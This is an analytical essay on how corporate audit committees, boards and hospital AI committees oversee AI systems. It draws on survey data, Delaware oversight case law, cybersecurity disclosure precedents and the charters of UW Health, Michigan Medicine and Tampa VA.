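Shareholders elect a company's directors, who divide the detailed work among committees. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must have an audit committee of independent directors. On the New York Stock Exchange, it needs at least three members who can read accounts, one of them with accounting or financial management expertise. The committee hires the outside auditor, reviews the accounts and hears from the internal auditors. The exchange also requires it to discuss how the company assesses and manages risk, which helps explain why new risks tend to end up there. Some companies, especially banks, have a separate risk committee.

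These committees oversee managers by questioning them and reading their reports, and don't test systems themselves. Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on information from officers and outside experts. This is sensible, because no director could personally check a large company's software, but a committee's oversight is therefore limited by the quality of the reports it receives.

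Suppose a health insurer uses an AI system to recommend which claims to refuse. Each quarter the audit committee sees a slide showing that the system handled 97% of claims within a day, that the project is under budget and that complaints are steady. The slide is accurate, but it doesn't show how often the system recommends refusing treatment that the policy covers. The committee would find out only if one of its members asked and somebody at the company had measured it.

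### How AI reached audit committees

*Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025), by the accounting firm EY, examined the filings of 80 of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. Of these companies, 40% said they had assigned AI oversight to at least one board committee, up from 11% a year earlier. The audit committee was the most common choice, at 21% of companies. Other committees, such as technology or nominating and governance, together accounted for 25%, and a few companies used both audit and another committee. Companies that chose another committee tended to describe its work on AI more fully, and more of them included AI oversight in the committee's charter.

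Smaller companies disclose much less. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on shareholder votes, reviewed more than 3,000 US companies and found that only 245, about 8%, disclosed any board-level oversight of AI (summarized in Morrison, 2026, *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations*).

These figures measure what companies publish, and EY (2024) cautions that a company may do things it doesn't disclose. A company is at least as likely to disclose things it doesn't do, since adding "AI" to a list of a committee's responsibilities takes almost no effort. Information about how managers report to the board on AI is more useful but less common. In 2025, only 16% of the companies EY studied gave any detail about this reporting, and 9% said anything about how often it happens.

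Boards and executives also disagree about who is in charge of AI. *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree* (Gerut, 2026) reports on a survey of 108 directors and executives by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer. Of the board members, 90% said senior executives and the people who report to them are responsible for leading on AI. That is the normal division of labour, and a board that ran AI projects would be a poor judge of them. But if the executives think the board shares the job, each side may expect the other to be monitoring AI.

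### How many directors have AI expertise

Published counts of directors with AI expertise differ widely. In EY's 2025 review, 44% of companies mentioned AI when describing their directors' qualifications. The Conference Board (2026), a business research group, put the share of directors with AI expertise at the large US companies in the S&P 500 at 2.7%, up from 1.5% in 2021.

Much of the difference comes from what each group counted. EY counted a company if at least one director had AI expertise, or if the company only said it wanted such expertise on its board. Without the latter companies, EY's figure falls to 35%. The Conference Board's figure appears to be a share of directors, although its press release seems to refer to companies in one place. If the figure were a share of companies, only about 13 in the index would have had a director with AI expertise, which is hard to reconcile with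 every other count.

The two figures are compatible. If a fraction *p* of directors have AI expertise, and they are spread at random over boards of *n* members, the share of boards with at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Large US boards have about 11 members, so with *p* at 2.7%, about 26% of boards would have an expert.

EY's *Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026) gives both kinds of figure for the S&P 500. According to proxy statements, the documents companies send to shareholders before annual meetings, 5% of directors had AI experience and 37% of companies had at least one such director on the board. The formula predicts 43%, which fits reasonably well if some boards have two or three of these directors.

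Different definitions account for the rest of the gap between estimates. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026) used ISS's classification of directors' skills and found a far higher number than the 13% of S&P 500 companies in a report cited by Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026).

| Source | Companies | Share of companies | Share of directors | What counts |
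|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY, 2025 | 80 of the Fortune 100 | 44% | Not given | AI in a director's biography, or expertise the board wants |
| The Conference Board, December 2025 | S&P 500 | Not given | 2.7% | AI expertise that the company discloses |
| EY, July 2026 | S&P 500 | 37% | 5% | AI experience in the proxy statement |
| Morgan Stanley, June 2026 | S&P 500 | 68% | About 20% of non-executives | AI skills, as classified by ISS |

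None of these counts measures how many directors could tell a good test of an AI system from a bad one. The experience in EY's 2025 review ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics, and most companies that added AI to a director's biography added it for someone already on the board. Morgan Stanley found that 62% of the directors with AI skills had joined their boards in 2022 or earlier, so those directors are unlikely to have been executives while a company was adopting today's AI. The 5% figure is probably the best estimate of how many directors of large companies claim relevant experience, and fewer are likely to be able to challenge a vendor's accuracy figures.

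### Time and workload

Audit committees know that they are behind on overseeing AI. Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition* presents a survey of nearly 250 committee chairs and members, conducted jointly with the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents audit firms. Of those surveyed, 82% called their oversight of AI governance emerging or limited, and 70% thought technology, including AI, was the skill their committee most needed. *Audit committees focusing on emerging risks like AI* (Cohn, 2026) reported the results in September.

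Auditors have a similar impression. Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI* (2026) describes a CAQ survey of partners at leading audit firms. Of these partners, 57% named AI governance among the biggest challenges for audit committees, and 51% named cybersecurity. Only 6% described AI governance at their largest client as advanced, while 46% called it early-stage and essentially reactive. Two-thirds said audit committees had themselves brought up the use of AI in the past year, so inattention by directors does not fully explain the problem. Audit firms may hope to sell services in this area, but committee members' own answers are just as pessimistic.

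Audit and risk committees must fit AI into agendas that already include approving the accounts every quarter, and many also oversee cybersecurity and the company's general handling of risk. Full boards discuss AI only intermittently, according to Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*, which draws on a late-2025 global survey of 772 directors and executives. Discussing AI at every meeting isn't necessarily the right target, since a yearly session with good test results could be more useful than a monthly update on strategy.

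Good test results may not exist, however. Morgan Stanley surveyed 200 executives involved in AI governance at companies with revenues above $100 million. Only 41% said their company had a complete inventory of the AI models it used, with a named owner for each, and the same share said testing and validation procedures were fully in place. At the other companies, even a well-informed director who asks how accurate a system is might find that nobody knows.

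### What Delaware courts require

Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. The modern rule began with the Delaware Court of Chancery's 1996 decision in *Caremark*, about a health care company that had paid roughly $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The court approved a settlement and said directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reasonable system for getting information to the board. It also warned that such a claim was perhaps the hardest in corporate law to win.

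The Delaware Supreme Court set out the current test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, for instance by ignoring clear warnings. In both cases the shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job, so carelessness or ignorance of the technology isn't enough.

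For years these claims almost always failed. That changed somewhat with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the Texas ice cream maker Blue Bell. In 2015 listeria in Blue Bell's products killed three people, and the company had to recall everything it sold. The complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. It also alleged that managers had received alarming test results for years without telling the board. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

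The Boeing decision of 2021 bears more directly on what an audit committee misses. Two 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing's audit committee was responsible for risk in general, but the shareholders alleged, citing the company's internal records, that neither it nor any other committee addressed aircraft safety. Managers' reports concentrated on production and business matters, and employees' safety complaints never reached the board. The Court of Chancery let the case proceed on both parts of the test, because the directors had no system for monitoring safety and then treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

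Both rulings came before trial, when judges assume that the shareholders' factual claims are true, and neither case involved AI. Boeing is still the best evidence that a committee responsible for "risk" can overlook the most important one. If the allegations are true, the committee's established focus on financial and compliance risk would explain the omission, and a committee devoted to safety would probably have asked about the software after the first crash. An audit committee could overlook AI risks for the same reason if its company adds AI to the committee's responsibilities without changing what managers report. No comparable court record shows this happening.

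### How far the duty carries over to AI

The duty of oversight applies most clearly where AI is central to the company's product and could hurt people. A company that makes driverless cars could hardly deny that the safety of its driving software is mission critical, but a furniture retailer could probably deny that its customer service chatbot is. In 2025, 83% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a risk, up from 12% in 2023, according to The Conference Board. Shareholders may quote those disclosures to argue that directors knew of the danger, but a disclosure that most large companies make is weak evidence of how important AI is to any one of them.

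Successful oversight claims also usually involve a legal violation by the company, and Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors responsible for business risks that turned out badly. This could be a large gap for AI, because an inaccurate model is often legal. But the gap is narrowing as legislators regulate particular uses. *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (Niemann, 2025) counts 136 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Most concerned deepfakes, but some regulated how insurers use AI to decide whether treatment is necessary. If the invented health insurer operated under such a law, its wrongful refusals could become a compliance problem as well as a business one.

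The legal standard is still low. An insurer whose audit committee discusses AI every quarter has a reporting system, and a court would be unlikely to find bad faith merely because the slides showed speed instead of wrongful refusals. That would change if an internal auditor told the committee that thousands of refusals were illegal and it did nothing. Fear of liability therefore gives boards a strong reason to assign AI to a committee and keep minutes, but a weaker reason to find out whether the AI works. It may also encourage executives to pass on bad news, since the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers owe a duty of oversight too.

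Some commentators link the shortage of experts directly to liability. The blog post *S&P 500 AI Risk Disclosure Hit 83% in Two Years* (Ho, 2026) warns that the 2.7% figure will interest plaintiffs' lawyers. It may, but the *Stone* test doesn't require directors to be experts. A board with a working reporting system but no AI specialist would be in a much stronger position than one that has a specialist but receives no reports.

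It can be simpler for shareholders to sue over what a company said about AI than over how its directors oversaw it. In June 2025, Apple shareholders brought a securities fraud suit claiming that the company had overstated how soon new AI features for its Siri assistant would be ready. Shareholders in such a suit must show a misleading statement and a loss to investors, so a court can penalize exaggeration without examining the board's oversight. This kind of suit offers no remedy when a company says nothing about its AI and never checks it.

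### Cybersecurity as a precedent

Cybersecurity, like AI, began as a technical subject that few directors understood, and most companies gave it to the audit committee. Among the large companies in EY's reviews, the share whose audit committee oversaw cybersecurity rose from 62% in 2019 to 78% in 2025. Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report 2025* (2025) found this less common at financial companies, where 41% of respondents said the audit committee had primary responsibility for cybersecurity, compared with 62% of all respondents.

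Over the same period companies built up the reporting that AI still mostly lacks:

| Share of large companies disclosing | Cybersecurity, 2019 | Cybersecurity, 2025 | AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight by a board committee | 81% | 96% | 40% |
| Expertise in a director's biography | 46% | 74% | 35% |
| Which manager reports to the board | 27% | 89% | 8% |
| How often managers report | 44% | 99% | 9% |

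Regulation produced some of this increase. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, began requiring companies to describe how their boards oversee cybersecurity and how they learn about the risks. The SEC had also proposed making companies disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise, but dropped the idea after commenters persuaded it that managers do most of the work on cybersecurity and that directors with general experience of risk can often oversee them well. No equivalent SEC rule covers AI, so companies can disclose as little as they like about how their boards oversee it, provided they don't mislead investors.

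It is much harder to tell whether the change in boards made companies safer. Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016) found that companies with a board technology committee were more likely to report a security breach than companies without one, though the difference shrank as the committee became more established. The committees probably didn't cause the breaches. Companies that expect attacks have more reason to set up a committee, and a company that looks harder will find more intrusions. Anyone who later compares AI incidents at companies with and without expert directors will face the same difficulty.

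A 2024 analysis by Diligent, which sells software to boards, and Bitsight, which sells security ratings, found that companies with a cybersecurity expert on the audit committee or a specialized risk committee had an average security rating of 700, on a scale from 250 to 900. The average was 580 for companies whose expert sat on the board but on neither committee. This suggests that an expert needs to sit on the committee that does the detailed work. But few boards had any cybersecurity expert, the two firms sell related products, and well-run companies may be better at both security and committee appointments.

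The courts have been lenient with boards about cybersecurity. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in a product used by thousands of organizations. Its board had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, but neither had reported to the full board about it in more than two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' suit in 2022. It thought the reporting was poor, but the committees were real and the shareholders had shown neither bad faith nor a connection to a violation of law. At Boeing, by contrast, nobody on the board was responsible for safety. A board that assigns oversight of AI to its audit committee might therefore avoid liability even if the committee tells it nothing about the company's AI.

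### Whether boards should appoint AI experts

The most practical objection to appointing AI experts is that they are scarce. Corporate Board Member's *Boards May Need To ‘Build’ Their Own AI-Literate Candidates* reports that companies struggle to find people with both AI expertise and substantial board experience. There are also fewer vacancies. Spencer Stuart (2026), a recruitment firm, found that 418 directors had left S&P 500 boards in the previous year, 15% more than the number appointed in 2026.

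Boards have helped create this shortage. *2026 Board Monitor US* (2026), from another recruiter, Heidrick & Struggles, found that 74% of the Fortune 500 board seats filled in 2025 went to people who had already served on a public company's board. According to Spencer Stuart, 64% of new S&P 500 directors had been chief executives or had a financial background. A board that insists on such experience will exclude most people who have spent their careers testing AI systems. It could instead appoint one of them and teach them how boards work, which is probably easier than teaching a retired finance chief to assess an AI system.

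A more serious worry is that the other directors will defer to the expert and stop asking questions, so nobody will notice if the expert is wrong or knows one kind of AI and not another. A specialist also takes up one of about 11 seats on a board that must also deal with pay, strategy and takeovers. Investors share some of these doubts. *Enhancing AI Governance* (Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood), a paper from the index company MSCI, warns in its foreword that reserving seats for specialists "carries real trade-offs" and asks boards to weigh them before changing their membership.

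However, a board without an expert defers instead to the company's managers, who usually want the project to go ahead. An independent director who knows the subject at least gives the others a second opinion, and may notice when managers present a slide about processing speed in place of one about accuracy.

The best evidence for putting AI experts on boards comes from research on financial experts. Agrawal and Chadha (2005) compared US companies that had to correct their published earnings with similar companies that hadn't. Companies were less likely to have needed a correction if an independent director with financial expertise sat on the board or its audit committee. The comparison doesn't prove that the experts prevented errors. Accounting is also an easier case, because auditors examine the accounts every year and give the expert something to question, while an AI expert would have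 little to question at a company that doesn't test its systems.

Many companies prefer to train the directors they have. In The Conference Board's survey of 130 executives, 26% said their company would focus on educating the board about AI or improving AI skills, and 21% said it planned to add directors with AI or technology expertise. The respondents worked in governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship (Morrison 2026, *AI Governance*), so they may not know how well their directors understand AI. Training is cheap and avoids making one director the board's authority on AI, but a few briefings won't teach a director to find the flaws in a validation study.

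Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, audit committees of listed companies can also hire independent advisers at the company's expense. The health insurer's committee could have doctors review a random sample of 300 refused claims without seeing the AI system's reasons. If they found 12 wrong refusals, the estimated error rate would be 4%, with an uncertainty range of about 2% to 7%. For an insurer that refuses 50,000 claims a year on the system's advice, that would mean roughly 1,000 to 3,500 people wrongly denied treatment. Every director could understand that result, even without an AI expert on the board.

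## Committees created specifically for AI

Some institutions have set up new committees for AI instead of relying only on existing bodies. Several hospitals have published their AI committees' rules, so these committees can be compared with older ones. If a committee designed for AI has the same fault as an older one, the fault probably doesn't come from the older body's history.

### How common they are

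In a federally funded national survey in 2024, US hospitals that used predictive AI reported who was accountable for evaluating it, and could give more than one answer. The most common answer was a committee or task force specifically for predictive models (66%), followed by department leaders (60%), a clinical decision support committee or some other general committee (56%), a senior executive (55%) and the IT staff (41%).

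Institutions have often added new committees while keeping the older ones. Most of the hospitals (74%) named more than one person or body. Only 97% named any, so at least a quarter must have named both a dedicated committee and a general one.

Hospitals could count a committee at their parent health system, so a single committee at a large system may account for dozens of the hospitals in the 66%. One person at each hospital, usually the chief information officer, answered the survey, and nobody checked what the committees did.

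### How many models hospitals check

The same survey asked what share of their predictive models hospitals had evaluated on their own data. The results depend heavily on whether one model is enough to count:

| Type of check | At least some models | Most or all models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after deployment | 79% | 58% | 18% |

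This explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Conteh and colleagues wrote in their October 2026 review that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored AI after deployment. They took the number from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), where it comes straight after the figures for hospitals that checked "all or most models". It matches the 58% in the table, so Conteh and colleagues seem to have left out that qualification. They also wrote that most of these hospitals lacked continuous detection of declining performance, which the survey didn't cover.

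*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) gives a third figure from the same survey, 53.3% for most or all models. That figure includes hospitals whose models weren't built into the records system, which probably explains much of the difference. The widely quoted 2023 figures, 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, also seem to be for most or all models, since Huang and colleagues found 62.6% and 45% on that basis.

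The "don't know" answers may be the most worrying in the table. Only about 3% of hospitals reported no monitoring, and the rest either monitored at least one model or didn't know whether they did. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's IT. If that person doesn't know whether anyone is monitoring the models, a committee is unlikely to be getting regular results.

Figures from Everson and colleagues imply that about 23% of hospitals using both predictive and generative AI did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models. In its 2026 questionnaire, the American Hospital Association (2026), which runs the survey, asks separately about the evaluation of generative AI and extends the question about accountability to all AI. No results from that round appear to have been published by early December 2026.

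### UW Health's committee

The University of Wisconsin's health system, UW Health, began with a separate working group for each AI tool. Each group knew its own tool well, but nobody could see all the tools together or hold them to the same standard. UW Health then created a Clinical AI and Predictive Analytics Committee (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022, *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*). Liao and colleagues doubt that they could have justified the committee before there were several tools to oversee.

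UW Health's committee includes clinicians, data scientists, IT staff, managers of clinical operations, staff from the diversity office and a law professor who works on ethics. It examines each proposal, then appoints a subcommittee with the expertise to investigate that tool. The subcommittees work like those of a drug committee, except that they keep meeting after approval to monitor the tool.

Before approval, the subcommittee must test the model on UW Health's own data, and clinicians must review its results. The tests cover the model's accuracy, how many alarms it raises, whether it is fair, whether it is worth the cost, and whether the action that follows a prediction helps patients. The subcommittee must also decide in advance what would trigger a new evaluation. These requirements cover much of what was missing from the drug-review file for the invented vancomycin tool, which suggests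 that the gaps in that file come from using a form designed for drugs.

The committee oversees AI that affects care, including tools for scheduling and managing beds. It works with the institutional review board so that every AI application is classified as either research, which the board oversees, or clinical use, which the committee oversees. The hypothetical model for double-booking patients would therefore still have a reviewer after the trial ended and the hospital adopted it.

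The committee does not review models with no clear connection to care. Liao and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will pay. Non-clinical projects at UW Health have adopted similar principles, particularly local testing. But billing was the fastest-growing use of predictive AI in the national survey. Among hospitals with predictive models, the share using them for billing rose from 36% to 61% in a year. A hospital that used payment scores to decide which patients to pursue for money could harm patients in ways a clinical committee would never see.

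By August 2022, the committee had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications. The rejected model had performed too poorly in testing. One of the retired models predicted crowded days in an emergency department so managers could call in an extra doctor. As the department got busier, the hospital increased its regular staffing and no longer needed the prediction.

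These results show that the committee could refuse a model and that somebody noticed when a tool was no longer needed. The people who built the system wrote the account, and it includes no case in which the committee withdrew a tool because it had started to fail. It also includes no patient outcomes, so it doesn't show that patients were safer.

### Tools that the FDA has already reviewed

UW Health's committee doesn't necessarily oversee AI in an FDA-approved device if the hospital can't modify the model and its performance is "well-characterized". Liao and colleagues give the example of software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. The exemption is reasonable for a narrow tool like this, since the FDA has examined the evidence and the committee has limited time.

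However, the manufacturer may be able to change a model even when the hospital can't. If it does so under an authorized change plan and the hospital has left review of the device to the FDA, neither the hospital nor the FDA will check the new version before doctors use it. The exemption made more sense when Liao and colleagues described it, four months before Congress explicitly authorized change plans.

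Dataset shift can leave a gap in oversight even if the manufacturer changes nothing. Suppose the eye clinic buys a different camera, or begins screening older patients whose cataracts blur the photographs. Only the hospital has both the new photographs and the patients' later diagnoses, and it has decided not to review them.

The loss of accuracy could be large. Conteh and colleagues describe an AI tool for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays whose AUC was above 0.95 on public datasets but about 0.70 in real hospitals. They don't say whether the FDA had authorized the tool, and there is no evidence that any device UW Health exempted has failed. A hospital could end the exemption whenever the manufacturer updates the software or the clinic changes its equipment, and still keep most of the time the exemption saves. It could also ask a specialist to check a sample of the software's results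 each year.

### Michigan and Tampa

Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* sets up a more centralized system. The committee meets for 90 minutes a month and votes to "endorse or defer" each proposal. At least six of the nine voting departments must be represented, and all the voting members present must agree, so one sceptical department can delay a tool that everyone else wants.

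The committee can have a new model run in the background for six months before deciding whether clinicians should use it. Hospitals needed this kind of test for the first Epic Sepsis Model. At the rate in the 2021 validation study, Michigan's hospitals would see well over a thousand cases of sepsis in six months, plenty to measure how many the model misses. The committee would learn much less in that time about a model for a condition that the hospital sees once a month.

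Much of the committee's power comes from the IT department seeking its guidance before committing staff or funds to an AI project. Sponsors therefore have a strong reason to apply when a project is expensive, but less reason when the feature comes with software the hospital already has.

The James A. Haley Veterans' Hospital in Tampa, Florida, approved the charter for its AI committee in July 2021. *Establishing a Hospital Artificial Intelligence Committee to Improve Patient Care* (2022) lists seven subcommittees, for ethics, product evaluation, education, data sharing, research, innovation and 3D printing. The ethics subcommittee works from six principles published by the World Health Organization, such as protecting human autonomy and ensuring accountability. The product subcommittee evaluates commercial AI for relevance, usability, risks, regulatory status, technical requirements and cost.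 Tampa treats FDA authorization as one of six considerations, whereas at UW Health it can help exempt a product from local review.

In August 2022 the Tampa committee was still evaluating its first few products, for pathology and radiology, so the article mostly describes how the committee planned to work. Michigan's charter also sets out rules, and neither document shows how well the reviewers apply them.

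### Old faults in new committees

A comparison with UCSF Health's drug committee shows that newer rules aren't always stronger:

| | UCSF drug committee | Michigan AI committee | UW Health AI committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular meetings | 85 minutes a month | 90 minutes a month | Subcommittee schedules vary by tool |
| Local testing before approval | Not usually needed for drugs | Six months in the background, if the committee asks for it | Required |
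| Scheduled check after approval | Yes | None in the charter | Yes |
| Withdrawal | Can remove a drug from the list | No power in the charter | Has retired tools no longer needed |

The AI committees do better on local testing, which matters more for models than for drugs. But Michigan's charter requires no second review after the committee endorses a tool, and its section on what follows endorsement covers only getting resources. As written, the charter provides for the same one-time approval that causes trouble elsewhere, even though this committee had no older procedure to inherit it from.

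The charter also does not grant the power to switch a tool off, yet Michigan's AI committee stopped the sepsis alerts in April 2020. A committee with respected members and direct access to the IT department can evidently act without written authority. Relying on this would be risky, because the next chair may be less confident or a department may refuse to give up a tool it likes.

The new committees also have little time. Michigan's regular meetings total 18 hours a year, about the same as those of UCSF's drug committee, although members also work between meetings. UW Health addresses this by giving each tool its own subcommittee, but the same specialists may be needed on all of them.

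The members' expertise is better suited to AI, though some people who could contribute still can't vote. At Michigan, pharmacists can comment on a dosing tool but can't vote on it, while lawyers, compliance staff and the patient experience office attend as guests when needed. Mayo Clinic has a separate board of patients and community members that comments on AI projects, according to *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, but it only advises the hospital's leaders.

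AI can also reach patients without review by a committee created for it. Liao and colleagues are confident that they catch tools built at the university and products sold as algorithms, but acknowledge that they may miss AI embedded in a broader product, which is how many hospitals received the Epic Sepsis Model. Outdated rules therefore can't be the only reason older committees miss such features. Both kinds of committee depend on someone recognizing the AI and reporting it. A full inventory of the hospital's software, with a question about AI in every purchase and upgrade, would probably help more than another committee.

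Dividing responsibility among several bodies can be reasonable. Banks do it deliberately, with developers, validators and auditors checking different things. The hospital survey can't show whether the 74% of hospitals with several accountable parties have divided the work this clearly, or whether each party assumes another is checking the models.

The new committees may be more lenient than existing review bodies because their members can be expected to get AI tools into use as well as review them. Tampa created its committee partly to overcome obstacles to using AI, including doctors' reluctance, and Michigan's is supposed to support AI tools and encourage trust in them. An institutional review board doesn't have to increase the number of studies. However, Michigan's unanimity rule works against leniency, and UW Health did reject a model. Michigan's charter, unlike UCSF's, has no rule on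 conflicts of interest, but a general hospital policy may cover them.

### Reviewing individual failures

Hospitals have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors discuss a death or complication without assigning blame and try to prevent another. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* proposes applying this method to errors and near misses involving AI. These reviews would start when something goes wrong, so they wouldn't depend on a sponsor applying for approval or a vendor announcing an update.

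After someone reports a problem, staff record what happened and preserve the evidence, including what the clinician entered, what the AI answered and which version was running. A group of clinicians and specialists in safety and IT then works out what exposed the weakness, how the error arose and how it affected care. The group assigns a correction to a named person and follows it up. If the hospital can't find the logs or identify the version, the group treats that as a problem to fix too.

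In one of the paper's cases, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks a new doctor for more methotrexate, and her pill bottle is labeled for daily use. Patients with her condition should take the drug weekly, and daily doses can be fatal. The AI relies on the label and recommends a refill. Reviewers who blamed only the model would miss the incomplete records from her previous clinic. The proposed corrections include an automatic check on how often patients take methotrexate and a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills.

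The paper recommends building these reviews into a hospital's existing safety system. The reviewers should be independent of AI developers and vendors, report to the patient safety or quality committee, and have the authority to assign corrections. The hospital should also decide in advance when the reviewers must alert its leaders, the vendor or a regulator. This independence would help if the AI committee had championed the tool that failed.

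The evidence for the method is thin so far. Two of the paper's authors classified five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 judgments, but they applied their own scheme to prepared examples. Real incidents would be messier, and the paper calls for trials in several institutions.

Case review also depends on somebody first suspecting that AI contributed to the error, and more trials won't change that. When the sepsis model failed to flag a patient, the doctor saw no alert and had no particular reason to suspect the software, so the case could look like an ordinary missed diagnosis. Researchers found the pattern by examining thousands of hospitalizations, and a hospital would need that kind of monitoring alongside its case reviews.

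### New, existing and mixed arrangements

No published study appears to have compared new AI committees, existing committees and mixed arrangements to see which catches the most problems. The American Medical Association's *Governance for AI* (2025) leaves health systems to choose between creating a new structure and expanding an existing technology committee.

In *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) reviewed frameworks for governing AI in health care and found repeated calls for an overarching committee with technical, clinical, ethical, legal and patient members. But most of the frameworks suited large academic centers, and smaller hospitals would struggle to find the staff. The paper therefore proposes five levels of governance, so that hospitals can set targets that match their resources. It bases its recommendations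 on what the frameworks have in common, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether hospitals that follow the recommendations have fewer failures.

Comparing hospitals with and without AI committees fairly would be difficult because hospitals with more money can afford both a committee and the people to test models. In the 2024 survey, 76% of hospitals in larger systems had checked most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reported a similar pattern for 2023, when better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate them. If hospitals with AI committees turned out to do more testing, most of the difference might be due to their greater resources.

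Entirely new arrangements also seem uncommon. UW Health's committee reports to existing clinical leaders, and Michigan's reports to an IT committee when it needs money. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* proposes adding a new kind of meeting to an existing safety system. For most hospitals, the practical choice is which jobs to give a new committee and which to leave with existing bodies.

The 2024 survey asked the same hospitals who was accountable and how many models they had checked, so researchers could use it for a first comparison among hospitals of similar size with the same records vendor and ownership. The results would still depend on hospitals' self-reports. A health system introducing AI committees one hospital at a time could run a better test by planting the same known errors in review files at every site, then comparing the hospitals that already had a committee with those still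 waiting for one.
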